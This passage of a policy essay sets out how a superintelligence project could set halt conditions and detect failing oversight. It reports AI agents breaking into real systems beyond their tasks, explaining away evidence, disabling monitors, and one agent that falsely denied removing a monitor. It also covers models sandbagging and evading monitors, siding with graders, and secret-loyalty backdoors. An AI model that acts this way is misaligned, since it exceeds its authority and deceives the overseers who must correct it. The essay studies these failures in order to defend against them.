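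Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested how an overseer's chance of success changes as the capability gap between it and the system it oversees grows. They had language models play four games in which one side was the overseer and the other tried to defeat it. From the results, they gave each model two ratings, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). An overseer should therefore win half its games against an opponent with an equal rating, and about one in eleven if it is 400 points behind.

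Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between rival models' answers. They fitted lines to the data and calculated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest system were 400 Elo points above the first overseer in general ability, using the number of intermediate steps that gives the overseers the best chance.

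| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help vote out a secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The chance of success generally fell further as the gap widened.

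Oversight looks less difficult if both sides improve together, because extra general ability helped the overseers more than their opponents in every game except Backdoor Code. In that game, smarter attackers wrote more working backdoors but were no better at fooling the overseer with them. A project can therefore make oversight easier by keeping the gap in ability small and choosing checks that favour the overseer.

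The drawback of small steps is that every one must succeed. If each of four steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is only 66%. Engels and colleagues apply the same reasoning over time. If each generation of AI brings a 10% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control falls below half after seven generations.

These percentages aren't forecasts for a real project. Engels and colleagues told the models to act as adversaries, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from escaping. The models they used are also much weaker than those of late 2026. A project could run the same method on its own monitors and models. A low success rate at the gap it planned to cross would be direct evidence that control is too difficult under current conditions.

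### Models that learn to please the grader

Tests of control are only useful if a model behaves the same way outside them. In reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for finishing tasks, an automated grader scores the model's attempts. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which of these it learned.

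*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. Researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research generated thousands of fake memos, articles and other documents and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed those preferences. Both copies then did coding exercises in which the model must first promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can then break the promise to complete the task.

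Højmark and colleagues did this with snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. An early snapshot broke its promise in 40% of runs when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and in 24% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

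Other tests gave similar results. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. Its choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

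This is one training run of an older model without its safety training, so the percentages don't describe any product, but the direction is still worrying. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to check will pass a control test, and may behave differently on work that nobody can grade. Much of a superintelligence's work would be of that kind. More safety training might not help, because it could teach the model what the safety graders like. A project could repeat the measurement at intervals during training. If the difference kept growing, its leaders would have good reason to stop trusting their other tests.

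### What happened when models reached real systems

The clearest evidence about behaviour comes from four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had set each model a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a target machine and find hidden information. They told each model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

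Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, uploading malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, so it looked for ways to pay for a phone number, failed, and found a free disposable email service instead. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

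In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described all this as a simulation. Anthropic accepted that explanation in July 2026, when it called the incidents closer to operational failures. It withdrew the explanation in September, after its researchers had restarted the model from points in the original record and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

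The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, but assumed that the exercise covered it. In reruns, it acted against the real site about 69% of the time. Evidence that the business was years old made almost no difference. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. An internal research model stopped by itself once it worked out that its target was real, but in most reruns it kept attacking. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own exercise unsolvable and tried to abort, but the abort command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times, and also looked for other targets.

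These incidents don't show that the models are uncontrollable. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between models, and Opus 4.7 obeyed a clear order to stay away. A better barrier would have prevented all four incidents. But barriers won't cover every case. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

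For a control trigger, the failure of the tests is more serious than the break-ins. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not detect misalignment this severe. The company missed the fourth incident in its first search of about 141,000 records, and later scanned roughly 481 million. It could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. A national project would rely on the same kinds of tests to decide whether to continue, and its first account of an incident could be just as wrong. It should therefore not restart work based on a model's own explanation.

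### What a better score can show

When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and its successors Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about interpreting the 30% figure.

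OpenAI reported a larger improvement. After its agents compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI built a simulation with very hard hacking tasks and, as bait, surrounding security infrastructure that a model could attack instead of solving the task. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went for these off-limits targets in 56% of runs. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did, and it still solved some tasks legitimately. The runs left out the safeguards OpenAI puts on its released models, so they measured the models' own tendencies.

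This is good evidence that developers can sharply reduce a known failure from one generation to the next, even as models become more capable. It counts against the idea that every step towards superintelligence must make models less obedient. The reduction also happened quickly, so a project that halted over such a failure might not have to wait long.

The behaviour may remain even if a model scores zero. If a model does something in none of 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 300 clean runs, the upper limit is about 1%. If 10,000 agents each had one such opportunity a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 attempts a day.

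OpenAI also designed the test around an incident it already knew about. Anthropic's experience suggests that the next serious failure may come from a situation nobody thought to test. A capable model may recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a user and a grader as a test and submitted the code the user wanted. Good behaviour during a suspected test is weak evidence of how a model acts when it suspects nothing.

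Other measurements of Astra are mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

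OpenAI stresses that Astra did this on instruction, and that overall it breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. Astra seems less inclined to misbehave but better able to hide it if it did. A project needs to count both violations and successful evasions, because counting only violations would suggest that control was getting easier when evasions suggested it was getting harder. I would not let a fall in violations offset a rise in successful evasions, because violations are counted only if they are detected.

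Control may still get easier as research improves. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models, and that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced it on a test the company had kept out of training. The largest gains might come from AI systems that do control research. Harris and Harris describe this as part of the leading companies' most developed plans, but they regard it as a hope. It requires agents that are at least as good at control research as they are at making AI more capable. Otherwise, automation would widen the gap between capability and control. Halting scaling while this research continued would test whether the approach works without making the control problem harder in the meantime.

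### Asking the experts

Harris and Harris asked 12 current or former researchers at frontier AI companies about the chance of losing control of a superintelligence once somebody builds it. They rarely heard an estimate below 10%. Typical estimates ranged from 10% to 80%, and many had risen over the previous year. Researchers with a financial stake in the companies gave much the same answers as those without one, which makes it less likely that the former were exaggerating the danger for commercial reasons.

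Twelve people is a tiny sample, and Harris and Harris did not choose them at random. The conversations took place in early 2025 or before. "Losing control" could mean anything from a system that ignores some instructions to one that takes over the world. The estimates also depend on what each researcher assumed about future techniques. Someone who said 80% may have been imagining today's methods, while someone who said 10% may have been assuming a decade of further research. Nobody has a track record of predicting this, because it has never happened.

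Public estimates vary even more. Engels and colleagues report that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers the chance negligible, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts it at 10 to 20%. They compare these estimates with US safety standards for nuclear reactors, which require the chance of core damage to be below one in 10,000 per year. The lowest typical answer in the Gladstone interviews is a thousand times that limit. The comparison is rough, because the reactor limit is annual and the AI estimate is for a single event, but a regulator who took even a 10% estimate seriously would not license the project.

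The interviews are therefore a reason for caution, but they would be a poor trigger for a halt, because leaders who wanted to continue could pick optimistic experts or argue about what the question meant. A fixed panel that answered the same precise question every few months could be more useful. If the panel's concern rose sharply, leaders would have reason to re-examine the technical evidence.

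### A trigger based on whether fixes keep working

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests judging how hard alignment is by how well developers can fix problems such as deception and cheating on tests. Alignment is probably hard if they struggle, and probably easier if they find fixes that keep working as models grow. A project could turn this measure into a rule. It should choose its measurements early and repeat them as capabilities advance.

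For example, a project might repeat them every time it increases effective compute fourfold. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, Anthropic used that interval for its own evaluations in 2025, while OpenAI used a doubling and Google DeepMind a sixfold increase. At each step, testers would measure how often the model goes for off-limits targets, sides with the grader against its developers, or explains away evidence that its actions are real. They would measure the rate of each failure with and without the project's best fix, then calculate the share of failures the fix removes. The invented numbers below illustrate this for one failure.

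| Effective compute | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 40% | 4% | 90% |
| 4 times | 40% | 8% | 80% |
| 16 times | 50% | 20% | 60% |

The rule could be to halt further scaling if the share removed falls at two steps in a row or drops below 70% at any step. This project would have to halt at 16 times its starting level. It would have shown that its fixes were becoming less effective as its models grew, and that it had no grounds for expecting them to work on a superintelligence. Nobody would have shown that control is impossible, or even that the model had done any damage.

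Some failures will be too rare to measure reliably as a share of test runs. For those, the project could cap the failure rate at 1% and require at least 300 runs without a failure. Testers should write new cases for every step and keep them from the people who train the model. Insiders told Harris and Harris that companies under pressure are tempted to apply a superficial fix and move on. Such a fix is much more likely to pass old tests than new ones.

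A separate condition is needed for evasion. At each step, testers would instruct the model to underperform or sabotage a task without the monitors noticing. If it succeeded more often than the previous model, the project would halt regardless of its other test results, because it could no longer be sure what those results meant. Based on OpenAI's published findings, Astra would meet the condition on off-limits targets but probably fail the one on evasion.

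The halt would apply only to larger models, so researchers could keep studying the current one. They could resume scaling after a new or repaired fix had passed fresh tests on the model where the old one failed, and after the monitors could oversee that model effectively. A fix that has passed at every step so far could still fail at the next, so the project should take smaller steps as it gets closer to superintelligence.

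## How can a project tell that its oversight is failing?

Oversight of a project's AI system and oversight of its leaders can fail independently. A director can ignore alerts from working monitors, and even an honest director won't be alerted to problems if the monitors are broken. The Gladstone trigger applies as soon as oversight is at serious risk of failing, so a project needs warning signs that appear before anything has gone badly wrong.

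### Oversight of the machine

A large developer runs far more AI agents than its staff can watch. Suppose the agents finish a million tasks a day and the monitoring software flags 1% of them. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alert, the project needs about 200 people who do nothing else. Developers therefore use AI to monitor AI, and people see only what the software passes on.

In the monitoring system OpenAI described in October 2026, small classifiers first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an AI investigator examines whatever still seems wrong. For sensitive work, another automated stage compares the agent's record with network logs before any alert goes to a person, according to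 Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

A system like this can fail in several ways, and a project can measure each of them.

| Sign of failure | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Agents work where no monitor covers them | Share of all agent activity that reaches a monitor |
| Nobody reviews the alerts | Time until a person opens an alert, and share that nobody opens |
| Models recognise tests as tests | Difference between behaviour in tests and in real work |
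| People can no longer read the reasoning | Share of known misbehaviour that monitors catch by reading it |

Coverage is the easiest of these to check, but developers still get it wrong. Diario TI reports that the attack on Hugging Face began in internal security evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer and found weaknesses that agents could have used to evade it. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

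CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that the reviewers also estimated that only about 75 to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring in July. Even 94% would be poor coverage if the other 6% included the most sensitive work, or if agents could choose to work where they weren't monitored. By November OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

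A monitor can also cover everything without alerting anyone. In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring while doing ordinary engineering work. In one case the monitor kept recording findings but nobody received an alert, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). In the other, the user asked the agent directly whether it had removed the monitor, and it wrongly said no. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

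OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that pages its security team immediately. Those ratings seem too low. An agent that switches off a monitor removes evidence needed to judge the rest of its work, so a national project should give every attempt to do so its top rating, whatever the agent's reason.

Monitors also miss problems, and OpenAI has a sensible way to estimate how many. It sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that its first-stage classifiers did not flag. If the reviewer found three real problems in that sample, the project could infer that all the unflagged activity contained about 60. The estimate will be too low if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the classifiers. Activity from OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents goes straight to the reviewer.

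A model's ability to recognise tests is a less clear sign that oversight is failing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that some models that often reasoned about whether they were in a test respected warnings more often in real work than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real work, so the tests had some value for comparing models. Because a test can be useful even when models recognise it, a project should track the size and direction of the gap between behaviour in tests and in real work.

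To measure that gap, OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has models continue them from the same point. For agents, a second model simulates their tools' replies. Inconsistent replies can reveal that the setting is artificial, and newer models may recognize a test that the previous generation did not. Overseers should therefore ask for an explanation if a project has used the same tests for two generations.

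The last sign in the table concerns a model's chain of thought. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes its plan to cheat in its chain of thought is easier to monitor than one that leaves the plan out. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

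OpenAI also said it had seen no evidence that Astra hides one line of reasoning inside ordinary text about something else. It infers that evasion may mostly be possible on tasks that need little reasoning, presumably because harder tasks force the model to write out its working. But this limit protects a project less as models learn to do more without writing anything down. Harris and Harris warned in 2025 that future models might do all their reasoning in a form no person can read.

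Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI dismissed in October, said he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what agents think, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI itself has concluded that it needs ways to audit models beyond the chain of thought.

A project could measure the decline by running its monitor twice on the same known cases of misbehaviour, once with the model's reasoning and once with only its actions. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of cases with the reasoning and 60% without it for an older model, but 70% and 60% for a newer one. The benefit of seeing the reasoning has fallen from 30 percentage points to 10, which means oversight is failing even if the newer model has never misbehaved in real work.

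### Oversight of the people

The ways leaders escape their overseers are harder to count, but many leave records. Harris and Harris want several leaders to approve major decisions, such as training runs likely to produce a model that could serve as a weapon. Each leader would represent a different concern, such as strategy, security or control. An overseer should worry if an approval is dated after the run began, if one person signs for two roles, or if a leader approves a long safety case within minutes of receiving it. A record with forty approvals and no refusals is ambiguous, because staff may be submitting only good proposals or nobody may be reading them.

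Boards can fail in the same way. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that "the function of the Board is to pretend to oversee the company." Some current employees disagreed. The interviewers thought OpenAI's arrangements would be fine for an ordinary software company but too weak for one that wants to build superintelligence. OpenAI said in November 2026 that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient, and that a board committee oversees those decisions. An outsider could learn a lot from how many of them the committee examined and how many it changed.

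Leaders can also control what their overseers hear. Harris and Harris report complaints from dozens of people, in government and in the AI companies, that the companies use their policy teams to filter information. Officials knew they weren't being told everything but couldn't reach the technical staff, and many researchers wanted to talk to the government but their employers didn't let them. An overseer can check for filtering by asking researchers and managers the same question separately and seeing whether the managers' answers are consistently more optimistic.

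Punishment of dissent is a serious sign that oversight is failing, but outsiders often can't establish that it happened. OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers in the same week, and two of the three had investigated the Hugging Face attack. The researchers allege that the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this and says that all three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once. Korbak says the company put nothing in writing and told him only that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which he says was part of his job.

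In a similar dispute in 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. He had previously written an internal memo criticising the company's security.

OpenAI may be right in both cases. Safety researchers can break rules, and a project that could never dismiss one would be easy for a spy to exploit. But the remaining staff can't tell whether a dismissal was justified, and they may keep quiet to protect themselves. A national project could require written reasons for dismissing anyone who checks its safety and have a body outside management review them first. It should also track how many concerns staff raise. If that number falls sharply after a dismissal, fear is a more likely explanation than a sudden improvement in safety.

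The most dangerous failure is for a single person or a small group to direct the AI without anyone else's knowledge. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and others, who could refuse. Advanced AI could do their work instead. The paper describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could build an AI workforce that is personally loyal to them. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which the systems might pass on to any later models they help build. Or a few people could get exclusive access to capabilities useful for a coup, such as hacking or weapons design.

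A secret loyalty is a backdoor that an insider plants in a model, so the checks for tampering also apply to it. Open loyalty to one person and access restricted to a few people should show up in the project's records. Overseers can look for instructions that tell a model to obey a named person instead of whoever lawfully holds an office, accounts whose use of the model nobody logs, and large amounts of computing power going to work that only a few people may see.

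The warning sign is a small group in control whose activity nobody outside it can inspect. The group's size alone doesn't prove that oversight is failing. Harris and Harris accept that security will require the group to be small, and one researcher told them that a single executive might eventually be the only person with access to a company's most advanced work.

Finally, the model may persuade the people overseeing it. Harris and Harris suggest testing for this with a controlled experiment in which testers use the project's own models to try to convince certain staff of something false but strategically important. Once the models are good enough at persuading staff, nobody should be able to query them alone. A project could also keep a few overseers who never talk to the model and compare their judgements with those of colleagues who do. This works only if people write the isolated group's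 briefings, because a model that drafts them can use them to persuade the group.

### Why silence proves nothing

Most of these signs are useful only if somebody reports them, and the person who should report them is often the overseer who is failing. If an agent mutes the alerts, the security team sees nothing unusual. A board that receives filtered reports will sincerely say it is satisfied. An overseer whom a model has persuaded will believe they now understand the situation better than their colleagues do. In each case, the project's leaders receive the same reassurance they would receive if oversight were working.

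A project can avoid part of this problem by treating a missing signal as a failure. For a monitored agent, the rule could work as follows.

1. Every few minutes, the monitor confirms that it has read the agent's latest records.
2. Each confirmation lets the agent keep working until the next one is due.
3. If a confirmation doesn't arrive on time, separate software stops the agent. Neither the agent nor the monitor can alter this software.
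4. A person finds out why the confirmation was missing before the agent restarts.

Help Net Security reports that OpenAI is planning a similar approach, in which it will require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work and automatically terminate any work whose monitoring is inadequate. This seems a better default than the one that let its agents keep working unmonitored, because an agent that disabled its monitor would also stop itself.

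The rule will stop some agents unnecessarily. If a project runs 10,000 agents and ordinary faults interrupt the monitoring of one in a thousand each day, ten agents will stop daily. Staff will ask for longer deadlines and exemptions, especially if the project is racing rivals, so overseers should track how many exemptions exist and who approved them.

The same rule can apply to people. An auditor could confirm every month that nobody had refused them a document, an interview or access to a system. If the confirmation didn't arrive, the authority above the project would treat that as a refusal. An auditor who was afraid to make an accusation, or had promised not to, could withhold the confirmation instead.

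A confirmation shows that the monitor is running, but a running monitor can process every record and still miss all the misbehaviour. To find out whether it works, the project has to plant fake incidents in the records and count how many it catches. If testers plant 50 in a month's records and the monitor catches 45, its detection rate is 90%. If it also flags 18 real incidents that month, the true number is probably about 20, so it probably missed about two. The test should continue until a person responds, because alerts are useless if nobody reads them.

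This estimate assumes that real incidents are as easy to spot as planted ones, which may well be false. Testers can plant only the kinds of incident they can imagine, and a capable agent trying to hide will avoid those. OpenAI partly addresses this by giving AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, then checking whether its safeguards would catch them. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data.

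OpenAI has also tested its improved monitors on a replay of the Hugging Face attack. According to Diario TI, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and it knew what the attack looked like when it improved the monitors.

A real case in September is better evidence than a planted one because it tested the monitors and the staff together. A model that OpenAI was training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors detected the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused some of its training.

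Testers can plant cases for people too. They could send the approving leaders a safety case with a serious gap, or have an executive ask an engineer to start a run without the required signatures. If the leaders approve the safety case or the engineer starts the run, the project has learned that its sign-offs are a formality, without the harm a real violation could cause. But staff who know about such tests may treat a real violation as another exercise, as Anthropic's models did with real companies, so the project should tell them to report every case without trying to guess whether it is a test.

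### Outside auditors

An outside auditor has less reason to hide a failure, provided the project doesn't control what the auditor sees. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the assessors would receive some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code and monitoring systems. OpenAI also linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord.

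The conditions drew criticism. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment teams and can choose which of its staff they speak to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi, welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That would be the most important check for a halt condition, because a project that ignores its own rules will also ignore the rule to halt.

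Some of the terms are worth copying. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers at least learn that something is missing. The terms of the earlier METR and Redwood review were weaker. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers were not free to disclose the removals.

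In a secret national project, the public might not see even a summary of the audit. The auditors would need security clearances and someone to report to who has authority over the project's leaders, such as an inspector general or a committee of Congress. The project should not choose the auditors or decide whom they interview.

Even an independent auditor is slow. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, but OpenAI had changed much of it by the time they published on 22 October. Auditors may also have too much material to read themselves. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. If auditors use the project's own models for this, a fault in those models could distort both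 the oversight and the audit of it. Auditors are therefore most useful for checking things that change slowly and that a person can read, such as permissions, approval records and the handling of complaints. Planted cases are better for checking the monitors from day to day.

### Getting bad news past the managers

Researchers who work with the models every day are the most likely to notice a failure early. Harris and Harris want the oversight team to talk to them constantly, without going through the leadership. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems. A former senior intelligence executive suggested to them a kind of ombudsman for AI control, and they want at least one full-time technical expert in that role, with some authority over development.

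Direct contact with staff is easy to arrange, and it makes filtering difficult because overseers can ask anyone anything. But it conflicts with compartmentalisation, because an overseer who talks to everyone learns secrets from across the project and becomes a valuable target for spies. It also works only if overseers understand the answers. A researcher worried about a subtle problem may not persuade a committee of officials, especially if the leadership sends a more confident researcher to disagree.

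The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, has formal procedures for this kind of disagreement among its staff. Employees can object to a draft before the agency adopts a position, which the NRC calls non-concurrence. Once the agency has a position, employees and contractors can file a differing professional opinion. Under an NRC directive (2023), a panel of employees who know the subject then reviews the objection impartially. A senior manager decides and must explain the decision to the person who objected, who can appeal. The directive forbids reprisals, and staff keep a separate right to go to the inspector general or Congress.

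A superintelligence project could use both procedures. A researcher could object to a draft safety case before the project passes a checkpoint, or challenge an approved one when new evidence comes in. The written explanation may be the most valuable part, because a leader who wants to dismiss a warning has to record a reason that an auditor can read later.

The NRC's timetable would be too slow for an AI project, which would need to decide most objections within days. The NRC aims to decide within 135 business days and to finish an appeal within another 77, or about ten months in total. If training methods kept improving at their past pace, the computing power needed to build a given model would more than halve in that time. The NRC does expect senior officials to act on an objection that seems to have immediate safety significance, and the 2023 revision added a faster process for some cases.

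Keeping a ban on reprisals also does not remove the fear of them. The NRC's directive cites a 2018 study of reprisal and chilling effects at the agency, and the NRC has also reviewed its staff's concerns about the dissent procedures. If staff have such concerns at an agency that publicly encourages dissent, a secret project in a race should expect its staff to have more serious ones.

A superintelligence project could let the people on duty in its monitoring and security teams send urgent warnings to the top without a manager's approval, for example if they saw a model copying its own weights or received an order to switch off a monitor. American intelligence agencies have a similar system. They use a category of message called CRITIC for information that may need the President's immediate attention, and they aim to get it to the White House within ten minutes.

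A fast alert system also spreads errors faster. In August 1964 an urgent US intelligence alert, known as a CRITIC message, warned that North Vietnam was about to attack American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. The attack almost certainly never happened, but the United States bombed North Vietnam in response. An emergency message from a monitoring team should therefore include the raw evidence, so that someone other than the sender can check it while the project takes easily reversible precautions.

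Each message should go at the same time to at least two recipients who don't answer to each other, such as the project's leadership and the senior members of both parties on a congressional committee. A message that goes only to the director achieves nothing if the director ordered the monitor off, and neither does one that goes only to the President if the order came from the White House. Somebody outside the project should send test messages at unannounced times and record how long each recipient takes to reply.

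## How are halt conditions set in advance?

A project with good warning signs must still decide in advance what each one obliges it to do. AI companies usually write such rules as if-then commitments: if a model can do something dangerous, the company must have a matching protection in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes these commitments as pairing a measure of danger, such as how much a model helps with cyberattacks, with a measure of protection, such as how often people get round the model's refusals. If danger passes its threshold and the company can't raise protection to the matching level, it should pause development or release until it can.

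### The parts of a condition

A complete halt condition specifies six things: what the project measures (the indicator), what result triggers a halt (the threshold), who takes the measurement, what work stops, how soon it must stop, and what would allow it to restart. The deadline can work like those in a nuclear plant's operating limits, which give staff a fixed time to repair a safety system before they must shut down the reactor.

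After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published a small working example of a halt condition in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors look for signs that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they find any, the safety, security and research teams receive a top-priority alert. If the teams can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

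The rule handles doubt well because a team that is still unsure after half an hour has to stop. Other developers can also plan for the computing power the monitoring needs, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. The monitoring applies to reinforcement learning and to tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol have tools. For Astra, OpenAI extended it to every use with tools.

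Some parts of the rule are weaker. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble, so an agent could keep working for an hour before anyone stops it. The word "expects" is also softer than the account in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), in which the teams pause immediately. The published rule has no condition for resuming work. Whether the 30-minute limit applies also depends on the alert's rating. OpenAI gave less than its top rating to the two agents that weakened its monitoring, so the limit would probably not have applied to either of them.

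### One specimen for each trigger

The conditions below cover one indicator for each Gladstone trigger. A real project would need many more, and the numbers are invented.

| Part | Security breach | Control too difficult | Oversight failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Daily check of stored weights and training data against their recorded fingerprints | Sabotage attempts, made on instruction, that the monitors miss | Planted incidents to which a person responds within an hour |
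| Threshold | One mismatch that no approved change explains | More than 9 missed in 300 attempts | Fewer than 40 of 50 in a month |
| Who measures | A security team outside the research division | Testers who don't train the model | Staff of an outside inspector |
| What stops | All use of the affected files | Training of any larger model | All agents that can reach weights or training code |
| Deadline | 4 hours after the mismatch | 24 hours after the result | 24 hours after the result |
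| What allows a restart | A clean copy, and an explanation that an outside inspector accepts | New monitors that miss none of 300 fresh attempts | Responses to at least 45 of 50 new incidents |

A fingerprint here is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the file changes the code, so the check can reveal tampering even if nobody understands what the altered weights do. It can't reveal tampering that happened before the project recorded the fingerprint. An attacker who can change both the file and the record will also go undetected, so somebody outside the project should keep the record.

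The control condition is stricter for restarting than for stopping. If both thresholds were 3%, a model that evaded the monitors about 3% of the time would pass or fail by luck, and the project would keep stopping and starting. Restarting requires no misses in 300 attempts, so a model that still evaded the monitors 1% of the time would pass only about once in 20 tries. This protection is lost if the project can repeat the test until the model passes. With 20 repeats, the same model would have a 63% chance of passing at least once. The condition should therefore allow only one retest for each real change to the monitors.

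The threshold in the oversight condition also allows for chance variation. Staff who normally respond in time to 90% of incidents will fall below 40 out of 50 by chance in about one month in a hundred, compared with about 92% of months if their true rate has dropped to 70%. A threshold of 45 would detect smaller declines, but staff still performing at 90% would miss it in more than a third of months.

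### Who has to prove what

All three examples are tripwires, meaning that a measured result triggers a halt when it crosses a preset threshold. Tripwires put the burden of proof on the people who want to stop, rather than on those who want to continue, as checkpoints do.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes four checkpoints in the life of a single model:

1. Before pre-training, the large initial stage of training, once the plans for it are final.
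2. After pre-training but before post-training, which improves the model at particular tasks and adds safety features.
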